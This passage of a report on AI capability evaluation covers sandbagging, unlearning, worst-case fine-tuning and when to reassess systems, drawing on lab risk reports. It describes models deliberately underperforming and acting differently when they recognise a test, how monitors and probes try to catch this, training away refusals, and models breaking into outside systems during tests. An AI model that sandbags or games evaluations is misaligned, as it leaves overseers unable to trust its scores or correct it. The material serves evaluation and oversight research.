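The second phase was better for measuring capability than its poor score suggests. Later analysis showed that training on one example of the right task brought out the hidden ability of both Cedar and Oak, but the blue team had no time to try this on the hacking task where Oak underperformed. The team also struggled because training sometimes improved honest models, by 10 percentage points in one case, so a gain did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An assessor who only wants to know how well a model can do the task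 can still use the higher score, whether or not the model was hiding its ability.

Even so, the higher score may partly reflect what the model learned from the training. Oak gained about 35 points from one example, but only 13 from its password. The experiment also used only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

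### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Such a model would be sandbagging, or performing below its ability on purpose. Suppose a model's true success rate is s, it sandbags in a share q of its test runs, and it succeeds in those runs at a lower rate s₀. The expected score is

m = (1 − q)s + qs₀.

If s is 60%, s₀ is 10% and the model sandbags half the time, it scores 35% on average. Running the test a thousand more times would only make the assessors more confident in the 35%, when the model can score 60%. They could calculate s if they knew q and s₀, but a model that sandbags well leaves little evidence for estimating either.

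A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, can still try its best, so awareness alone does not lower a capability score. Awareness is a bigger problem for propensity tests, since a model that behaves well because it recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. It also lets a model sandbag only when it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models recognised evaluations, behaved differently in them, and lowered their performance to the level of a weaker system. In late 2025, they thought basic monitoring would probably catch the models of the time if they sandbagged.

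Reading transcripts is the simplest check. Assessors or other AI models search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the answers for mistakes that look deliberate. Anthropic, for example, checked 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6. If a reader finds no sandbagging in a random sample of that size and would have recognised every case, the 95% upper limit on the rate of sandbagging is about 0.3%. If the reader recognises only one case in ten, the limit is about 3%. The blue team found no suspicious behaviour in any of Cedar's transcripts, and a clean sample of any size would prove very little about a model like that.

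Testing the reader on known cases can show how good it is. METR has published MALT, a collection of transcripts containing behaviour that undermines tests, including sandbagging. Some examples arose naturally, and others came from models that researchers had prompted to misbehave. A reader that misses many of them isn't good enough, but even if it catches them all, it may still miss kinds of sandbagging that the collection doesn't contain.

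Assessors can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal signals. The blue team trained probes to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave Cedar high scores for deception across many tests, but they were also triggered by harmless habits of speech in other models and did not work on Oak. The team could not tell which results to believe and mostly ignored them, although relying on the probes would have improved its predictions somewhat.

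Fine-tuning on the task worked best in these experiments, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for now to remove possible sandbagging. The training examples have to come from the task being assessed, because training on other tasks failed to expose a model that underperformed in only one area. Training against refusals had no effect on either Cedar or Oak. Fine-tuning on the task might also fail if a model actively resisted the training, and an experiment with simple password locks can't rule that out.

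### How much effort is enough

Critics say developers stop too early. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should train special versions of their models for dangerous tasks and test those. When the essay was written, only OpenAI had committed to this, and the author found limited evidence that it was following through. In the discussion below the essay, someone who had helped start such testing in 2022 recalled colleagues agreeing that fine-tuning would come eventually, but almost three years later it was still not the norm.

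Developers answer that unlimited elicitation measures a system nobody has. With enough money and expert examples, a company could train many models to do something dangerous, but the result would show more about the training than about the product it planned to release. A commenter on the essay made the related point that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release, because other people will later build better scaffolds for it.

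The developers' argument is strongest against extensive training on a model whose weights are well protected. If the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, so people will have access to fine-tuned versions. METR adds that thieves or a company's own staff could modify a closed model, and that among many ordinary users, some will find prompts the assessors missed. AISI tries to match the effort to the attacker, since a lone amateur and an organised group differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power.

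Much of the elicitation that critics want, such as training on one worked example, is also cheap. In AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in the narrow hacking test that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600, not counting staff time. METR's companion protocol calls for a computing budget worth at least twice the human labour a task would take. For a task that would take a specialist ten hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $2,000 per run, far more than AISI spent.

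To judge when more spending stops being useful, Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $100 and two succeed, each success costs $50. This figure usually falls as the budget grows, because more attempts have time to finish, then rises as attempts that won't succeed use up the extra tokens. The lowest point is a reasonable guide to what an attacker who cares about cost would spend. A government that wants to break into a particular network may spend far more, so an assessor worried about that threat has to test with budgets above that point.

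Staff time is often the tighter limit. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, but an outside assessor may get much less. METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. When its access ended, small changes to the scaffold were still bringing substantial gains and many failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.

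METR's guidelines ask assessors to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that another team probably couldn't do much better. They also suggest testing this by asking a second team to beat the score with the same model. If the second team succeeds within a few days, the first one stopped too early.

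## What changes when a system is modified, and why it is hard to measure

Assessors use elicitation to find the best way to run a system as it stands, but people keep changing the system after the assessment. A modification is any change to a configuration after its assessment. Some modifications change the model's weights, and others change only what surrounds the model. In a system that learns during use, the weights keep changing as people work with it.

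| Modification | Who can make it | Would the assessor know? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer, customers who buy fine-tuning as a service, or anyone if the weights are public | Often, unless the weights are public |
| Compression (storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs more cheaply) | Whoever holds the weights | Only if told |
| Removal of knowledge | Whoever holds the weights, who can also try to reverse it | Of the removal, usually; of a reversal, only if the weights are closed |
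| Tools, scaffold, memory | The developer, business customers, ordinary users | Rarely, since customers build much of this on their own computers |
| Budget | Whoever pays for the computing | The developer can see each customer's use |
| Filters | Whoever runs the model | An outside assessor, only if told |
| Learning in use | The developer switches it on, and users then steer it | That it happens, yes; what the system has learned, only with good logs |

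The developer of a closed model knows of every change to the weights. Outside assessors know less, since developers sometimes change the models they serve without announcing it. Once the weights are public, nobody has a list of the versions in circulation.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a new scaffold adds 12 points on a programming test and web access adds 5 on a chemistry test. The 5 points could still be the larger improvement if points on the chemistry test are much harder to gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used a common unit for such comparisons, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the multiple of training compute, the computation that goes into training a model, that would have bought the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the modification, and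 an unmodified model of the same kind would need compute C′ to reach it, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means the modified model does as well as an unmodified one trained with five times the compute. AISI uses the same kind of measure when it compares elicitation techniques to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took published results for what they called post-training enhancements, which are ways to improve a trained model without training it again from the start, and converted them. The models are now old, but the spread of the estimates is still instructive:

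| Enhancement | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Facts, mathematics, dates | over 20 | unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Several benchmarks | over 9 | about 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that explores alternatives (LATS) | Programming | over 10 | about 80 times |
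| A fine-tuned copy of the model picks the best of 100 solutions | Mathematics | over 26 | about 200 times |
| Training on human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | Following instructions | over 3,900 | unchanged |

The entries are lower bounds because the published results often showed only that a small modified model beat a particular larger one. The gains were also uneven. Toolformer, for example, did not improve noticeably at translation even though it had a translation tool. Fine-tuning for these enhancements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who lacked the money to train a frontier model could still improve one.

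The conversion is easiest to follow in an example from mathematics. Researchers had a second model choose among candidate solutions, and they trained it to check every step instead of only the final answer. This raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. In the same study, a model with roughly 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, at 72% instead of 52%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, then

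compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The answer depends heavily on how much the extra compute would have helped. If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same 8 points would convert to 200^(8/10), or about 69. A huge gain can therefore mean either that a modification works very well or that more training does little to raise scores on that test. Davidson and colleagues made the same assumption about Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers that also took a majority vote over its answers, and got a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark. They concluded that the assumption was probably wrong there.

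The measure has other weaknesses. A technique's gain can vary with model size. The larger model in the comparison may have been poorly trained for its size, which exaggerates the gain, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. The measure is meaningless for many agents, because no amount of training compute lets a model browse the web without a browser.

Later estimates have similar problems. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, covers the training that teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. It puts the gain at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. In the one case where Epoch AI could separate the effect of the training from the effect of letting the model think for longer, about half the gain came from longer thinking. Epoch AI also had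 to guess which models shared a common base. A controlled experiment avoids this guesswork. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one on a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an early language model, but a result at that size may not hold for frontier models.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues instead compared scaffolds by price, using results for 18 models on tests of agents. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the price of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold cut would equal roughly two years of progress. Scaffolds also explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. However, most of the scaffolds were specialised for one test and might do worse on others.

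Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, so that two enhancements worth 10 each would be equivalent to less than 100 times the training compute, but they had too little data to check. Eli and Joel, working with the risk assessment group SaferAI, tried to use the estimates to forecast how much a model would gain over time, and concluded that this would take new experiments. For now, a compute-equivalent gain is a reasonable warning that a modification is large enough to matter. It can't replace a new test, because a gain of 10 on science questions is very weak evidence of whether the programming assistant can now break into a server.

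### Gains and losses hidden in an average

A model's average test score can stay the same while one of its abilities gets much worse. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a Qwen model with 80 billion weights. After training on legal material, the model's score on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.4% and its score for following instructions by 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A customer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed the drop.

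The researchers, several of them at Thomson Reuters, trained seven models from three families on legal or medical data. They compared each trained model with the original on 52 measures, drawn from 28 benchmarks, and ran every version three times. The measures covered what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions.

Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, caused the most damage. In a comparison under matched conditions, it led to an average loss of about 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The Llama models lost up to 29.4% of their multilingual performance after instruction tuning. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The techniques that reduced the losses also reduced the models' gains in law.

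Some of these losses are probably changes in propensity rather than ability. After instruction tuning, the Gemma models' compliance with underspecified requests fell by 54.9% because they refused far more often. Llama's answers covered 14.1% less of the relevant content, but after a round of preference tuning they covered 4.8% more than at the start. Llama probably never lost the ability, since it returned so easily. An assessor would have to elicit the ability again in the modified model to find out, which a fixed set of benchmark prompts does not do.

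An average can hide a dangerous gain just as easily. If a system improves by 20 points on one of 20 kinds of task and stays the same on the rest, its average rises by only one point. Thede and colleagues also found that preference tuning intended to improve legal expertise made some models slightly less likely to refuse unsafe requests, by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. Assessors therefore have to compare each kind of task separately. With 52 measures, however, about two or three will appear to change by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so a surprising result needs a second test.

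### Knowledge that comes back

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. They usually train the model to give wrong or useless answers on the dangerous subject while preserving its other answers. If this worked, it would be a better safeguard than refusal, because someone who stole or jailbroke the model would have no dangerous knowledge to recover. But a poor score after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may still have it and merely have stopped using it.

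Researchers check this by lightly retraining the model and seeing how quickly the knowledge returns. In the cleanest version, they make the model forget a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and test it on the rest. If the two groups of facts are unrelated, the retraining can't have taught the model the tested facts, so any knowledge it recovers must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which leading unlearning methods failed this test, with recovery rates above 88%. It also cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

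A model that has unlearned a name can produce it again after further training on text that never mentions it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes a model that had unlearned parts of the Harry Potter books. After researchers retrained it on text about characters close to Hermione that left out her name, the model could produce her name again. When the original unlearning had been light, such retraining recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time.

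Newer unlearning methods have not reliably solved this problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all the removed performance on WMDP's biology questions returned after 200 training steps, and that no method it tested withstood fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method did very well on tests of forgetting, but that retraining weakened the effect too. Even storing a model's weights in a less precise format can weaken unlearning. In *ReLearn* (2025), this reduced a measure of forgetting by 9.7% for one older method and 18.2% for another. Anyone who compresses a model to save money might therefore partly reverse its unlearning without noticing.

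Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest an explanation. Training after the main phase may add shallow mechanisms that suppress certain answers in certain contexts but leave the underlying knowledge in place. Their method suppresses the knowledge in several overlapping stages so that retraining on one part does not restore all of it. This made the knowledge harder to recover.

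Some methods leave less to recover. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares its models with one that never trained on the removed material. This is a sensible standard, because a model that has lost something should relearn it no faster than a model learning it for the first time. One of the paper's variants stayed close to that standard throughout the retraining. That is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own method, and they used only a small amount of retraining, which a determined attacker could exceed.

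Removing knowledge from a model and keeping it out is easier for a developer that controls the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* shows that the developer can store the weight change that removed the knowledge and reapply it after each round of fine-tuning, with little extra work. The developer can't do this for copies of a public model on other people's computers.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

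OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Testing the released version would have shown mainly how often it refused. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open model should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it. OpenAI therefore made a version of the model that was as dangerous as it could manage in biology and computer security, and tested that version without releasing it.

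In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to bring an open-weight model's refusals close to zero, which did little harm to its general ability. They then trained it further, giving it a web browser for biology and a command line for security exercises.

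The biology results changed a great deal. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The modified model beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In security, training brought at most a small improvement, within the margin of error. The released model had not refused the security exercises, so training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too soon.

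OpenAI compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that it had judged below its High threshold. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model beat o3 on only one, by a single point, and in outside tests the two scored about the same. It did worse than o3 in security. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training, and the company published the weights.

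This is much stronger evidence than a refusal test, because OpenAI had expertise and training methods that few attackers could match. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. They also acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out before the main training. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do.

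OpenAI tested the model with the techniques of 2025, so the result may become outdated as better techniques appear, and OpenAI cannot recall the released weights. Newer AI models may produce some of these techniques. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes experiments in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. These scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score much more than the scaffolds it wrote for itself. A public model may therefore become more capable because someone else has released a better one.

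### Scaffolds built for the old version

Assessors may work for weeks to fit a scaffold to a model, and a new version of the model may not suit it. Suppose the programming assistant's scaffold accepts one command at a time, but the new version has learned to send several at once. The scaffold rejects them, and the score on the security test falls from 55% to 48%, even though the model may well have improved. METR calls these spurious failures. An assessor who expects the old scaffold to work has little reason to look for them, especially when a lower score is reassuring.

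Gundlach and colleagues found that such mismatches are common. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, moving from a general scaffold to a specialised one made some models cheaper and more accurate, but others less accurate or more expensive. On most of the benchmarks, changing the scaffold substantially changed the models' ranking.

The assessor has to make two comparisons. Running both versions in the same scaffold shows what the new weights change in that scaffold. Running each version in the scaffold that suits it best shows how far the whole system has advanced, provided the assessor puts the same effort into both. If the old version had a month of elicitation and the new one has an afternoon, the second comparison will understate the change.

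The difficulty remains when the new model is tested without a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to work without their scaffolds. Models of the same size performed worse than the scaffolded systems they were copying, although larger models or longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap. Some of the ability may therefore belong to the scaffold and model together, as with the calculator in the earlier example.

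### Too many combinations

Five scaffolds, four sets of tools, three budgets and three fine-tuned versions make

5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 configurations.

Running all 180 configurations through AISI's narrow hacking test would cost about $640,000, based on the $3,600 per configuration worked out earlier and not counting pay for anyone to read the failures. If someone adds another tool set next month, the number of configurations will rise to 225.

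The obvious economy is to start from the standard configuration and change one thing at a time. This needs only 12 configurations, the standard one and 11 alternatives. It works if the effects simply add up, but often they don't. Here is an invented example for the security test:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 10% | 15% |
| New scaffold | 12% | 40% |

The new scaffold alone adds 2 points to the original 10%, and the larger budget alone adds 5, so adding the effects predicts 17% for the two together. The actual figure with both is 40%, because the new scaffold lets the assistant work for hours without losing track, and only the larger budget lets it run that long. An assessor who tested each change separately would have missed most of the risk.

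A better plan is to test each change separately and then spend the remaining money on the combinations most likely to reinforce each other, such as a long-running scaffold with a large budget. Experts have to choose those combinations and may choose badly.

### Testing the strongest configuration

If one configuration were at least as good as all the others at every kind of task, assessors could test only that one and treat its success rate as an upper limit for the rest. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning follows this reasoning, which makes sense when the question is whether any version of a system could cross a threshold. If the strongest version falls well short of the threshold, small changes to the weaker ones matter much less.

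There may be no single configuration that is strongest for every kind of task. Web browsing helped the modified gpt-oss in biology, but in security the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. *AI4AI at Test-Time* similarly reports that scaffolds by different builders corrected partly different errors, so an attacker who switched between them could do better than with the best one alone. Assessors therefore need at least one strong configuration for each kind of task they worry about.

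What counts as plausible depends on the attacker, as it does in elicitation. Testing the strongest version also doesn't show how the ordinary one behaves, because training away the refusals removes one of the behaviors that customers and regulators want to know about.

### Comparing two versions directly

When only one thing has changed, assessors can run the old and new versions on the same tasks under the same conditions. Tasks that are easy for both versions or too hard for both provide no information about the difference between them, so a paired comparison focuses on the tasks where the results differ.

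Suppose the old version solves 40 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 52. If they had attempted different sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −2 to +26 points, and the assessor could not rule out that nothing had changed. Now suppose they attempted the same tasks. The new version solved 16 that the old one failed, and failed 4 that the old one had solved. With b = 16, c = 4 and n = 100,

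improvement = (b − c) / n = 12 points,

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n ≈ 4.3 points.

The interval is now about +4 to +20, a much clearer result for the same money. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 tasks on which their results differ would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1% of the time. *AI4AI at Test-Time* uses a paired test of this kind over 3,900 items to compare the same model with and without its best scaffold.

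Such a comparison can only find changes that the tasks measure, so it is of little use on a saturated test. It also requires the old version to remain available, and it can't separate the effects of several changes made at once. An unchanged scaffold may favour the old version, for the reasons given above.

Comparing each version only with the one before is riskier still. If a system gains 2 points with every update, each gain may look like noise, but after ten updates the system has gained 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of a similar effect across companies. Each open model might be only slightly more capable than the last, so the series could reach a dangerous level without any release that looked like a large step. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

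### Systems that learn in use

Each modification discussed so far has produced a new version that someone could, in principle, stop and test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems for which this is no longer true. Its example is CodeBot, a programming assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that after six months the model that passed the assessment no longer exists.

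CodeBot can become less safe through ordinary use, without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have honest purposes, so CodeBot learns to comply when someone objects. The same weights hold its abilities and its safety training, and learning can overwrite either. *CapTrack* makes this risk more credible because it found that ordinary legal training changed how often some models refused unsafe requests.

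The essay proposes limiting drift by requiring a developer to keep the deployed model within a measurable distance of the assessed one, and to assess it again if it moves too far. The essay does not say how to measure the distance, but it could be measured as the change in the capability state. Suppose the assessment put an upper limit of 30% on CodeBot's success rate at a dangerous task, and the threshold is 50%. We can still conclude that CodeBot is below the threshold as long as its success rate has risen by less than 20 points.

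Measuring that rise is harder. The distance between the old and new weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide, as the work on unlearning shows: 200 steps of training brought back nearly all of a model's removed biology knowledge, and rounding the weights alone could weaken the removal. Testing behaviour is more relevant, but tests are expensive, and frequent tests raise false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise at least one in a year with a probability of

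1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%,

if the results are independent. A stricter alarm would miss slow changes. If CodeBot refuses dangerous requests 1% less often each week than the week before, hardly any weekly test would notice, but after a year it would refuse only 59% as often as it did at the start.

The essay also raises the objection that a continuously tested system would learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. Developers could largely avoid this by testing a copy of the model with learning switched off. Like any assessment, this would give a result valid for one moment, and the limit on drift would determine how long developers could rely on it. This method is much less practical if every customer's CodeBot learns separately, because developers would have to copy thousands of models.

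The essay also proposes keeping logs of what the system learned, giving regulators continuous access, and separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. It suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals too, which might reveal damage before the behaviour changes. According to the essay, none of this is ready, and methods for examining a model's internals mostly assume that the model doesn't change. Stored unlearning updates are more modest but already exist. A developer could reapply one after each period of learning, then test whether it still works.

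In January 2026 the essay described learning of this kind at scale as still some way off for frontier models. It contrasts CodeBot with today's models, whose assessments it treats as valid until their weights are next updated. That is too generous, because a new scaffold can add a lot to what a model can do. The essay also excludes systems that only store notes or documents, because their weights stay fixed, but these systems can also learn in use. Davidson and colleagues describe Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the computer game Minecraft. Voyager wrote programs for skills it worked out, saved them in a library and combined simple ones into harder ones. Some newer agents also rewrite their own scaffolds. An assessment of Voyager with an empty library would soon have been out of date. But an assessor could read the library and delete a dangerous program, whereas nobody yet knows how to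 reliably read and delete what a model has learned in its weights.

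## When a system is assessed again: fixed dates and triggers

A developer can't run a full assessment after every new prompt, tool or round of training, so it needs a rule for when to run the next one. A calendar rule requires an assessment at fixed intervals, such as every six months. An event rule requires one for a specified event, such as a release, a fourfold increase in training compute, a new set of tools or a serious incident. Under a measured-change rule, the developer runs quick tests often and does a full assessment when the results move by more than a set amount. Assessors call such an event or measured change a trigger.

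The programming assistant passed its assessment in March. A six-month calendar rule would require the next one in September. An event rule covering new tools would require it on the day the assistant got web access. A measured-change rule with a limit of 5 points on the security test would require it before the score had risen from 40% to 55%, provided somebody was running the test.

### What each rule catches and misses

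A calendar rule works even if nobody notices a change, and nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. This makes it the best protection against slow drift, such as an assistant refusing 1% fewer dangerous requests each week. But the system may change the day after an assessment and then go unassessed until the next date.

Deadlines can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first safety policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months. It finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving how they elicited the model's abilities, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval is reasonable if more careful tests find abilities that hurried ones would miss, but it doubles the time a change can go unexamined.

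An event rule can require an assessment before the developer makes a decision. If a company has to test a model before releasing it, the result can still stop the release. But someone has to define the event, and words like "significant" leave room for argument. Small updates may add up to a large change without ever triggering an assessment. A rule triggered by release also never applies to a model that the company keeps internal.

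The event that should trigger a new assessment may also go unnoticed. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into the systems of outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. According to a follow-up letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office (2026), the earliest incident happened in April and nobody detected it for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A rule requiring a new assessment after every serious incident would not have triggered one from April to July.

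A rule based on measured change avoids arguments about which updates count, because it depends on their combined effect. It can also spare a developer unnecessary work. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 stated the conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, so the company could rely on the existing analysis.

It is hard to choose what a trigger should measure. In 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that it called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's long commentary, reports that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above the released Claude Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A trigger based on the index might not have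 required a new assessment, but one based on the research test probably would have.

The measure may also stop working as models improve. Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability have saturated. Anthropic has also admitted that it did not always immediately recognise a sharp acceleration in its model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on a company filing.

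The rules fail in different circumstances, so a developer gets the most protection by using all of them and assessing the system again as soon as any one of them requires it.

### From compute multiples to periodic reports

The earliest safety policies mostly relied on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently the training uses it. A model trained with twice the computing power, by methods that are twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example in which both factors triple in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the time until effective compute has grown by a factor of m is

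12 × log(m) / log(9) months.

The last column of the table applies this formula to the early rules of three developers.

| Early policy | Compute trigger | Calendar rule | Months to reach the compute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months | 7.6 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 9.8 |

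Anthropic's rule included a safety margin: a model had to be far enough from the threshold that a sixfold increase in effective compute would not take it across. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, so if the developer had estimated the margin correctly, effective compute could grow by another factor of 6/4 = 1.5 after that point without the model crossing the threshold.

The rule was logical, but nobody could estimate the margin well. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The new version of the policy dropped the fixed margin but kept the fourfold trigger, alongside the six-month limit for improvements made after training.

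Compute multiples also miss improvements made after training, such as web access, a new scaffold or a larger budget for each task. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore used calendar rules as well as compute multiples, to catch these changes.

The later policies rely more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its fourfold trigger with regular reports on all its models, described below. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, mainly uses event rules. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning, if they mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

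Google DeepMind dropped its multiples in February 2025. It now promises to test its most powerful models regularly, with an "alert threshold" meant to warn the company that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The threshold builds a safety margin into the test result, but a promise to test "regularly" doesn't commit the company to any particular date.

An outsider could check whether a developer had kept to "every three months" much more easily than whether a change was substantial. SaferAI, the risk assessment group, grades developers partly on how often they evaluate their systems. It looks for intervals defined by both growth in compute and fixed periods of time, a standard the newer policies have mostly moved away from.

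### Anthropic's reports in 2026

Anthropic now publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests of that model. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report, which assesses the danger from all of its models together and the safeguards around them.

A risk report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, either because they might act against their developer's intentions or because they might automate AI research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

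Two events require Anthropic to publish an analysis between reports. The first is the release of a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is a decision by the company that an internal model meets that description. It then has 30 days to publish, but the decision may come long after staff began using the model.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and rated the risk in four areas:

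| Area | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model in a high-stakes setting | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic did not wait for its next main report, which was about six months away, to assess its next large advance. It published a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that it introduced in April. That report included a section on observations that could change its conclusions. Listing these in advance is useful because it gives readers some idea of what should trigger a new assessment.

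Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, using the full 30 days. The report had a section on unreleased models, and its analysis of misalignment focused on Mythos 5 and Model 2. (A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developer would object to.) Without the report, the public might never have learned that Model 2 existed. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

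Staff nevertheless used Model 2 heavily, including to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, because no release was planned. If a model that helps build its successors has a serious flaw, the damage could spread without customers using that model.

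The August report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited the recent security-test incidents as the reason, but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the higher rating reflected greater uncertainty. Anthropic had asked a copy of Mythos 5 to review the draft with access to internal documents, and published the model's finding that senior staff had disagreed about the rating.

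The timing of this change shows why a coverage date shouldn't be a strict cut-off. Anthropic only began looking for the incidents on 23 July, eight days after the coverage date. Its policy allows a report to include more recent information, which need not be complete. Under a strict cut-off, the report could have repeated "very low" in August even though the company already had reason to doubt it.

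Another correction concerned an earlier lapse in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for guarding against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

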